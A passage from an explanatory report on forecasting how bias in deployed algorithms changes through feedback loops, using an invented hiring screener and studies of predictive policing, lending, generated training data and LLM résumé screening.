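Suppose again that group B's applications come from 10,000 people who each apply 20 times, now to 20 different employers. If all 20 use the invented screener with the same cut-off and it gives a person the same result each time, its 48% recommendation rate means 4,800 people get 20 recommendations each and 5,200 get none. If the 20 decisions are independent, people average between nine and ten recommendations, and almost certainly everyone gets at least one. The group's total recommendations and its impact ratio are the same either way.

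The next table shows what happens if only some of the 20 employers use the screener and recruiters at the rest independently recommend half of all applicants. The last column compares group B with a group of the same size that has a recommendation rate of 50%.

| Employers using the screener, out of 20 | Members of group B with no recommendation | Extra people because of the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
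| 10 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 15 | 163 | 6 |
| 18 | 1,300 | 50 |
| 20 | 5,200 | 200 |

Systemic rejection stays rare until nearly every employer uses the screener, then rises steeply. A forecast based on the first few customers would therefore be a poor guide to the risk once the screener dominates an industry. The numbers in the upper rows are probably too low, because recruiters tend to agree about which applicants are strong or weak, and other vendors' models may make similar decisions to the screener.

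To fill in such a table with real data, the developer would need to know where else people apply and what happens there. It can count how many of its own customers each person applies to, as was possible with the pymetrics data, but it would have to ask applicants about their applications elsewhere.

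## Modelling feedback between decisions and later data

Until now, the invented screener's gap of 2 percentage points against group B has changed only for outside reasons, such as a new mix of applicants. The screener's own decisions can change it too. The developer may retrain it every year on what happened to the people it recommended, and rejected applicants may stop applying. Each year's gap then depends on the one before. In the simplest case,

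next year's gap = *k* × this year's gap

If *k* is 1, the loop preserves the disparity. If *k* is greater than 1, the loop enlarges it, and if *k* is between 0 and 1, the loop shrinks it. Engineers call loops that enlarge a difference reinforcing and loops that shrink it balancing. With 200,000 applications a year, group B would lose this many recommendations:

| *k* | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
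|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 32,500 |

The first year is the same in every row, so a forecaster can't tell from first-year results which row applies. They have to estimate *k* from how the system and the people around it are likely to behave, and in practice *k* may change from year to year.

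The first step in modelling feedback is to find the loops. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) reviewed 24 papers and identified five places where a decision can feed back into a system.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system next | Members of a group with a low admission rate stop applying to a college |
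| Individual | The people themselves | A news feed shifts its readers' opinions |
| Feature | What the system records about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Model | The data available for retraining | A hiring model learns only about the people it selected |
| Outcome | The result the system tries to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

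One system can have several of these feedback loops at once. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, so a forecaster can't infer a loop's effect on bias just from knowing that it exists.

The last row is an example of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. Suppose 4% of borrowers in every group would default at the normal interest rate. The lender charges more to groups it considers risky, and the extra cost adds half a percentage point to a group's default rate for each point of predicted risk. If the lender first predicts 12% for group B, 10% of the group default (4 + 6). After retraining, the prediction is 10% and the default rate is 9%. For group A, a first prediction of 4% leads to a default rate of 6%, then 7% after retraining. Both groups approach 8%, and the gap between them halves each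 time, so *k* is 0.5. At 8%, the disparity is gone and the lender's predictions look accurate because they match the default rates, but both groups default twice as often as they would at the normal interest rate.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled it as an urn, a container of coloured balls. In their simplest version, one officer covers two areas:

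1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area it represents. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes in too. The chance of finding one equals the area's true crime rate.
4. Nobody records crime in the other area that day.

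Suppose the true rates are equal, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to area A 60% of the time and so finds about 60% of the new crimes there. The records seem to confirm the original split, although the correct split is 50/50. Across many runs, A's long-run share of patrols averages 60%, and in 95% of runs it falls between about 50% and 69%.

Starting with 6 red and 4 black balls gives the same average but a much wider range, from 30% to 86%. In about a quarter of those runs, B ends up with more than half of the patrols. A long history of biased records therefore preserves a disparity more reliably than a short one.

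The result changes if the true rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols approaches 100%, whatever the starting split. Their standard of fairness is patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52%.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Leaving chance aside, the two sets of records grow according to

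B's records / 40 = (A's records / 60)^(B's crime rate / A's crime rate)

This gives the following shares of patrols for area B:

| Total records | Equal rates | 10% in A, 11% in B | 10% in A, 20% in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 51% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 56% | 97% |
| Share in proportion to crime | 50% | 52% | 67% |

With rates of 10% and 11%, the loop first corrects the mistaken starting split and then slowly overshoots. B's share would reach 90% only after more than 100 trillion records. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would pass 90% before 10,000 records. Because the speed varies this much, a proof about the long run can't be used to predict what will happen in a city over the next five years.

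Discarding old records greatly speeds up the process. If the system always kept 1,000 records, with each new one replacing an old one at random, B's share would typically reach 90% after about 28,000 new records, even with rates of 10% and 11%. Real systems do limit how much old data they use. To model this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

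One way to correct for feedback in predictive policing is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often they patrol each area. Suppose officers make 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and find crime on 10% of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each area, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. Police can filter the records this way without changing the software.

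Crimes that residents report don't depend on where patrols went, so including them weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area 59.9% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. When reported crimes are included, the correction applies only to the discovered crimes.

That calculation assumes that residents report the same proportion of crimes in every area. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that dropped this assumption. Districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes received fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warranted. Discarding some of the officers' discoveries would not fix this, because the unreported crimes never entered the records.

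### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records of drug crime with estimates of actual drug use. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use by combining a national survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

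The researchers then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. After each recorded crime, the algorithm temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby, much as earthquake models do for aftershocks. It chose places for extra patrols for every day of 2011. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

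This first result involves no feedback, since the patrols didn't affect the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, and used those records for later predictions. Predicted crime became increasingly concentrated in the places the algorithm had already targeted.

The two results rest on different assumptions. The human rights research group HRDAG says in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. But the loop does depend on the extra 20%, which the researchers chose rather than measured. If patrols had instead deterred enough crime to reduce the number of recorded crimes, the same algorithm would have moved officers away. The news organisation The Markup (2021) points out that the study also didn't use predictions that PredPol had supplied to a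 police force.

A feedback loop can disadvantage different groups in different cities. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using PredPol's method and traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed bias through feedback. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer simulation. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, both sometimes drifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods. A forecast for Baltimore based on the Oakland result could therefore have got the direction of the bias wrong.

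### Evidence from police forces

A randomised trial in Los Angeles tested the software on actual patrols. From November 2011 to January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 small target areas. A human analyst chose the areas on some days and an algorithm on others, and officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but more crime occurred there. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's areas in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%.

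The trial tested something different from the Oakland simulation, although their results are sometimes contrasted. The trial's algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, rather than drug arrests, so patrols had less influence on its data. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, and crimes recorded on either kind of day could affect later choices on both. Brantingham and colleagues add that they had no data on stops and searches, and that they can't tell from their comparison whether arrests were biased under both methods.

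There is also a possible conflict of interest. Two of the three researchers had co-written a 2015 paper on the software's effect on crime. Several of that paper's authors held a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) gives more direct evidence on the direction of the loop. It studies a US jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where police added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used in November 2019. This changed the places PredPol flagged, but it kept calculating the places it would have flagged before the change, without sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare the flagged places officers were shown with similar places they would have been shown without the change.

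Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 flagged places. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose was weaker. Whether the feedback loop raises or lowers predictions therefore depends on which crimes the software counts. Suppose that patrols in 1,000 places prevent 3 serious crimes and add 5 traffic incidents to the records. The software's predictions for those places fall if it counts only serious crimes, but rise if it counts both, because the total number of records increases by 2.

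Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests for both traffic incidents and serious violent crimes, so a balancing loop in patrol locations doesn't guarantee fair policing. A simulation that tracks only where officers go would not show these wider disparities.

Jabri measured the effect of only one round of targeting. Evidence on the effects of years of retraining is scarce, partly because the companies haven't released their raw data. The feedback loop can start only if officers act on the predictions. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, which analysed PredPol's predictions, could not establish whether officers had spent their free time in the flagged areas or whether the predictions had led to particular arrests.

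### How a loan changes later credit scores

A lending decision can change the borrower's own prospects. Repaying a loan raises a credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a rule that gives a disadvantaged group more loans can help or hurt it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when each happens. For one round of lending,

change in a group's average score = Σ π(*x*) × τ(*x*) × Δ(*x*)

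The sum runs over every possible credit score *x*. The term π(*x*) is the share of the group with that score, τ(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the average change in score for those who do. People who are refused keep the same score on average.

In the paper's experiment, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, then

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

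A borrower's score rises on average only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs ρ to be above 80% to make money. If it lends only where it expects a profit, it therefore lends only to people whose scores will rise on average. A rule can cause harm if it makes the bank lend to people whose ρ is below two-thirds, because their scores will fall on average.

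In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 300 have a 75% chance, 300 have a 60% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. A bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Loans made | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 200 (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 500 | +16.1 |
| 800 | +11.6 |
| 900 | +5.6 |
| 1,000 | −0.4 |

A rule might require the bank to approve this group and a better-off one at equal rates. If the bank already lends to 20% of both, the rule changes nothing. If the rule raises this group's rate to 50%, the group's average score rises more than it would have without the rule. At 90%, the average still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100%, the average falls, which they call active harm. The risk is greater for a small group, because the bank protects its profits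 by keeping the larger group's rate near its preferred level and moving the smaller group's rate to match.

Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It is often more cautious than requiring equal approval rates overall, but it is not always better for the disadvantaged group. If the bank already approves a larger share of that group's future repayers than of the other group's, the rule can lead the bank to lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

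Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and unrestricted profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither fairness rule lowered it, because the bank was already more cautious.

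The scores and default rates were real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumptions, and they strongly affect the result. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points in the invented example, lending to all 1,000 people would raise the average score by 24.8 points instead of lowering it by 0.4. The experiment therefore shows that equal approval rates can backfire, but not that they did for any actual borrowers.

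The model also leaves out some of the harm of being refused, such as having to borrow elsewhere at a higher price. It assumes the bank correctly estimates people's chances of repaying. If the bank underestimates those chances for a disadvantaged group, it refuses more people who would have repaid, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. A forecaster would need to check for such underestimation before using the model to argue against a fairness rule.

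### When badly served users leave

Sampling loops can make a system look better while it serves a group worse. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that are less accurate for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, the company collects less of their speech, and a retrained model may be even less accurate for those who remain.

A hypothetical example shows how this can escape notice. Suppose a product has 900 users who are native speakers and 100 who are not, and it misunderstands 5% of what native speakers say and 20% of what non-native speakers say. Each year, 5% of the native speakers and 20% of the non-native speakers leave, and nobody joins. After five years, 696 native speakers and 33 non-native speakers remain. If everyone speaks to the product equally often, the overall error rate has fallen from 6.5% to 5.7%, although the product hasn't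 improved for anyone. If retraining then raised the error rate for non-native speakers, more of them would leave and the loop would be reinforcing.

New users can offset the loss. The number of non-native speakers would stay at 100 if 20 joined every year. A forecast therefore needs rates of joining as well as leaving. The company also has to keep counting the people who left, because a survey of current users would miss those with the strongest complaints.

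### Building a simulation with FairSense

These models each follow one or two loops with fixed assumptions. A developer usually faces many uncertain quantities at once and has to decide which deserve attention. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, present a tool for this. It works as follows:

1. The developer describes the system, including the prediction model and the rule that turns predictions into decisions.
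2. The developer describes its surroundings: a dataset of the people affected, and a rule for how each decision changes them. The rule includes chance, because people don't all respond in the same way.
3. The developer lists possible values for the design choices, such as the cut-off score, and for the uncertain facts, such as how far a default lowers a credit score.
4. For each combination of values, the tool simulates many rounds of decisions and records how unfairness changes. It repeats the simulation until the average is stable.
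5. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each choice or fact explains.

She and her colleagues tried this on three cases, one of which concerns scores that estimate a patient's risk of opioid addiction. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe too little. The patient may then visit more doctors, which can raise the score again. To save time, they also ran a smaller selection of combinations of values that included every pair at least once.

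| Case | Combinations | Most important factor | Variation explained | Time for all combinations | Time for the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Whether the bank maximises profit or follows equal opportunity | 77% | 2.3 hours | 6 minutes |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Type of prediction model | 97% | 3.9 hours | 39 minutes |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Share of crimes discovered outside the hot spots | 69% | 119 hours | 40 hours |

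The smaller selections ranked the factors in a similar order, so computing time needn't be a serious obstacle. In the opioid case, the gap between men's and women's average risk scores grew from 0.25% to 2.9%. The developer's choice between two common types of model accounted for nearly all of that increase. In the policing case, the main factor is mostly a fact about police work, which a department would have to measure.

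The percentages depend on the ranges that the developer enters. In the policing case, the discovery rate varied from 20% to 50% outside the hot spots and from 80% to 100% inside them. The outside rate explained about 15 times as much of the variation as the inside rate. If the two ranges had been equally wide, the ratio would have been roughly 7, assuming the same straight-line effects. A developer who is overconfident about a value will enter too narrow a range for it, and the tool will rank it as unimportant.

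The measure of unfairness can also mislead. In the lending case, the regression used the largest increase in the approval gap since the start of the simulation. A policy whose gap stayed at 20 points would score 0, while one whose gap rose from 2 points to 6 would score 4, so the first would look fairer. She and colleagues found that the profit-maximising bank was fairer in the long run than the one following equal opportunity. Before relying on that finding, a developer should compare the size of the gaps as well as their growth.

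### Checking a simulation against real behaviour

She and colleagues didn't test their simulations against real outcomes. They explain that a full test would mean running a system in every possible configuration on real people, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They compared their results with those of the lending model by Liu and colleagues and the urn model by Ensign and colleagues, and found that their results were consistent with both. But they had taken many of their assumptions from those same papers, so agreement was likely even if the assumptions were wrong.

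The other simulations have a similar weakness. They start from real crime records or credit scores, then add assumed behaviour. The real starting data can make them look better tested than they are. None of these studies predicted how a disparity would change over several rounds of a deployed system and then compared the prediction with what happened.

Testing a single round of feedback is more practical. One way is Jabri's comparison of flagged places that officers did and didn't see. A lender could follow the credit scores of applicants just above and just below its cut-off, who are otherwise similar, and use the difference in place of the assumed 75 and 150 points. The developer of the invented screener could check whether people it rejected were less likely to apply again the next year than similar people it recommended.

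Even a good estimate from one round becomes less reliable when a forecaster applies it repeatedly. Suppose the screener's developer estimates *k* at 1.1, but the true value could be from 1.0 to 1.2. After one more year, the 2-point gap would be between 2.0 and 2.4 points. After five, it would be between 2.0 and 5.0, assuming *k* stays constant. The developer would do better to forecast a year or two ahead and measure *k* again than to publish a single figure for year five.

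## Feedback through human judgement and generated training data

A recruiter who uses the invented screener every day may gradually start judging applicants as it does, even when the screener is off. If the developer then trains the next version on that recruiter's decisions, the new version learns the gap again from those decisions. Generated text can also pass on bias, because new models learn from text that earlier models wrote and employers use models to screen résumés that other models helped write.

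### How people learn a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. The first had three stages:

1. Fifty people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
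2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, half of them sadder, the model answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 50% of the time. Then, for 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and had a chance to change their own.

When the model disagreed with them, people in the third stage changed their answer about a third of the time. They were following advice, as the participants in the hiring experiment did. The new finding is that their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for each set, also became more likely to be "more sad". The share rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. The average was 56%, which was 0.84 standard deviations above their unaided answers. Researchers usually call an effect of that size large.

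The model enlarged the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent, matching the true average only 63% of the time. When answers are hard to predict, a model scores best by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this with artificial answers. When they switched 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the model reproduced a 3-point bias. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", the model answered "more sad" every time, because no other strategy would be right more often.

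A model that instead answered "more sad" in a random 53% of cases would have reproduced the bias without amplifying it. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) likewise found in *Data Feedback Loops* that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A screening model trained on the decisions of recruiters who often disagree about borderline applicants is therefore more likely to amplify bias than one trained on consistent decisions.

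People did not amplify the bias in the same way. Fifty participants who learned from other people's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Another 50 worked with those answers, and their own judgements hardly changed. Beliefs about the source also affected people's judgements. People who used the model but thought it was a person reached 55% in the last block, as did people who saw human answers and thought they came from AI.

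Accurate systems improved people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. Working with one that overstated the answer by 25 points raised their own overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7, an effect of 0.28. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies, where 50 people used only one algorithm for five blocks. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence was equal.

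The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six portraits, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. After seeing the generated images, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations. But participants had just looked at pictures labelled as financial managers, so some may have been choosing faces that resembled those pictures rather than changing their minds about the profession.

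### Whether the change would last in a job

Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long the learned bias lasts. Evidence from longer use is scarce. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, which describes a project on prolonged contact with AI, notes that little is known about how it affects people's social thinking.

Recruiters differ from the participants in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. They have years of experience and colleagues to argue with, which should make them harder to sway. But they also see far more of a system's output than the participants did, and they rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so little would correct a bias they had learned.

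The size of the bias probably matters more. The face model was off by 15 points and the dot algorithm by 25, while the screener's gap is 2 points. In the dot task, people took on about 8% of the algorithm's bias in the main experiment and 20% in the longer follow-up. If the same proportions held for recruiters, which is only a guess, they would acquire 0.2 to 0.4 points of the screener's gap. Recruiters would pick up a consistent pattern much more easily, such as rejecting nearly everyone with a career gap. The forecast for women returning to work may therefore need to allow for this feedback loop even if the one for group B doesn't.

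The experiments also stopped after one turn of the loop. Nobody trained a second model on the answers from people in the third stage, so the results establish each step of the loop but not that the bias keeps growing. The first group's bias was 3.1 points and the last group's averaged 6.3, which would make *k*, the yearly multiplier in the earlier feedback examples, about 2 per turn. If *k* stayed at 2, everyone would answer "more sad" every time after three more turns, which seems unlikely because people can see the faces.

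In a direct test, recruiters would rate a set of résumés without the screener's help at three points: before they start using it, after six months of use, and a month after they stop. Recruiters who adopt it later could serve as the comparison group.

### How generated training data can lose minority cases

When developers train a model on an earlier model's output, unusual cases can disappear in three steps:

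1. Some are missing by chance. If 1% of reports mention a rare condition, a batch of 100 generated reports has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none.
2. Models tend to produce typical outputs, so even a very large batch may contain too few unusual cases.
3. The next model learns the reduced share as if it were the true one, and reduces it again.

Real data limits the loss of minority cases. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the real records, and its share of each model's output is only 80% of its share of that model's training data.

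| Round of training | Minority share, generated data only | Minority share, half real data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 16.7% |

The share shrinks towards zero when all the training data is generated, but settles at 16.7% when half of it is real, because the real data in each round replaces some of what was lost in the previous one. Anyone forecasting the effects of generated data therefore has to state how much real data stays in the mixture.

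In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, an early set of experiments on fairness, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of image generators in which each learned only from its predecessor's pictures. With celebrity portraits, the gender group that the researchers treated as the minority fell to 0% of the output. The pictures also deteriorated with a more balanced collection of faces, but the groups kept their shares. The researchers concluded that it is hard to predict which category will come to dominate. In a chain trained on pictures of digits, with colours standing in for social groups, using half real data slowed the decline.

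They also found that monitoring such a chain can miss its decline. In some experiments, each new classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned. The classifiers looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when checked against those labels, and the decline showed only when they were checked against the original data.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in medicine in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained language models on radiology reports, then trained each later generation only on the previous one's reports. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of the reports. They reset the model to its original state every time, so the decline came from the data rather than from repeated retraining.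 Generated data also came to over-represent middle-aged men. Generating more data didn't prevent the loss, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies the model had generated. They measured the gender gap, defined as the difference in how often the model recognised the right profession for men and for women, combined across professions. The gap was 13.2 points after the first training on real biographies.

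| Training text | Model at the start of each round | Gap after five rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | Previous round's | 12.6 |
| Real openings, generated endings | Previous round's | 19.4 |
| Real openings, generated endings | An earlier version | 17.9 |
| Generated from three real examples | Previous round's | 13.5 |
| Generated from three real examples | An earlier version | 18.9 |

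In the rows with real openings, people had written nearly half of the text, yet the gap still grew. This differs from keeping whole real records because a complete biography includes the career a woman actually had, whereas a model given only an opening that identifies her as a woman can still generate a stereotypical one.

The gaps for individual occupations changed a lot, but a developer who tracked only the combined gap, 13.5 in the fourth row, would have concluded that little had happened. The model already recognised female nurses more often than male nurses, and that difference grew from 9 points to 29. For professors, the gap in favour of men shrank from 22 points to 4. Overall accuracy also fell, from 80% to 72%.

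The proportion of biased material in a training mixture can also affect tasks differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) varied that proportion and found that the pattern of effects differed between tasks closely related to the bias, such as detecting misogyny, and loosely related ones, such as detecting hate speech.

Output can drift even without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss et al. (2026) had one model draw a person, another describe the picture, and the first draw from the description, over and over. The people in the pictures became younger and, mainly when the subject was an emotion, more often female. He et al. found a drift towards middle-aged men, so forecasters can't assume that every chain of models drifts towards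 the same group.

### When models screen what models wrote

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use the models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether the screening models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, and had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The model then picked the summary it judged stronger, its own or the original.

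After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. This is how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose a human-written one, so at 82% a model would choose its own 91 times out of 100. Three of the models still chose their own summaries when human judges thought the human-written ones were better.

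The preference was much weaker when models compared their own summaries with another model's. GPT-4o even favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for machine-polished writing. If so, whether applicants use a model at all would matter more than whether they use the same one as the employer.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The simulation screened only ten résumés at a time and included no human reviewers, so these figures don't predict how much real applicants gain.

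Telling the models to ignore who wrote a summary reduced the preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama-3.3-70B. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 30%, but some of this reduction could come from added noise. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have reduced it to 41%, while making the screening worse at recognising good applicants. An employer should check whether the majority vote also makes screening less accurate before adopting it.

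Unequal access to writing tools could turn this preference into a gap between groups. Suppose the invented screener recommends 54% of applications written with a model and 44% of the rest, regardless of the applicant's group. If 60% of applicants outside group B use a model, the screener recommends 0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 44% = 50% of them. If only 40% of group B's applicants use one, it recommends 0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 44% = 48% of them. Unequal access alone would account for the whole expected gap. A paired audit that changed only names would miss this gap, and so would a back-test on résumés from before the tools existed.

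The likely losers are people who can't afford the tools, don't know that others use them, or write in a language the tools handle badly. But access to the tools could also narrow the gap between applicants. Xu and colleagues cite research in which help with writing résumés increased hiring, and applicants who struggle with written English might gain the most from it. To forecast whether the tools would widen or narrow the gap, a developer would have to survey which applicants use them.

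Over time, applicants might copy the style that passes screening, and employers might retrain their screeners on the applicants who passed. Xu and colleagues warn that this could entrench one model's style, but they did not study this feedback. They tested the preference for that style and simulated the shortlisting.

### Keeping some judgements independent

None of these studies followed a complete feedback loop in a deployed system. People learned bias from models in experiments, and researchers trained real models on generated data, but in chains they had set up for the purpose. The conditions for such loops already exist outside the laboratory. He and colleagues report that 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use, so its text is entering records that later models may learn from.

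The screener's developer has a practical problem, because "real data" may no longer be independent of the model. A recruiter's decision counts as human judgement, but it partly reflects the screener's scores if the recruiter saw the score first or has worked with the screener for a year. The developer could ask employers to have recruiters assess a random 5% of applications without seeing the score. That would be 50,000 applications a year, 10,000 of them from group B, enough to measure the recruiters' own gap between groups to within about 1.1 percentage points. At a minute each, the assessments would take about 830 hours. Some of these recruiters should be people who have never used the screener, since using it may already have changed how the others judge applications.

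## Recording the forecast and checking it against outcomes

Recruiters' independent assessments show how the hypothetical screener differs from human judgement. To learn whether the forecast was right, the developer must also have recorded it before launch, with a date, somewhere nobody can change it unnoticed.

Suppose customers will use the screener to fill 200 positions in its first year. Each position attracts 5,000 applications, 1,000 of them from group B. The record might look like this:

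| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| System and period | Version 1 at the current cut-off score, for twelve months from launch |
| Present process | Recruiters recommend 50% of applications from every group |
| Expected result | The screener recommends 50% of other applications and 48% of group B's |
| Range, with 80% probability | 46% to 51% for group B |
| Yearly total | 4,000 fewer recommendations for group B, with a range from 8,000 fewer to 2,000 more |
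| Single positions | An impact ratio below 0.8 at about 7 of the 200, with a range from 1 to 17 |
| Assumptions | Between 43% and 52% of group B's applicants are qualified, customers keep the tested prompts and cut-off, and nobody retrains the screener during the year |
| Result that stops the release | A gap of more than 4 points against group B in the first 50,000 applications |

The entry for single positions depends on how much the gap varies from one position to another. Suppose back-tests suggest a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance contributes a standard deviation of about 1.8 points at a position of this size, so the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 1.8²) = 4.4 points. If the screener recommends 50% of other applicants, an impact ratio below 0.8 means a gap of more than 10 points, which is 8 points above the average gap, or 1.8 standard deviations. About 3.4% of a normal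 distribution lies beyond that point, which gives 7 positions in 200. The range comes from repeating the calculation with an average gap of 4 points against group B and 1 point in its favour.

One figure may not suit every occupation. At pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants at 8 of 48 positions in computing and mathematics, but at only 2 of 64 in sales.

The assumptions help explain a miss. If group B's rate turns out to be 44% and half the customers raised the cut-off, the developer probably misjudged its customers rather than the software. It should still count the forecast as wrong, because some assumption fails in almost every deployment, and a developer that withdrew its forecast each time could avoid recording almost any miss. The developer should also list what it isn't forecasting, such as how many people will get no recommendation from any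 employer, so that nobody mistakes the omission for a prediction of no harm.

### Scoring the probabilities

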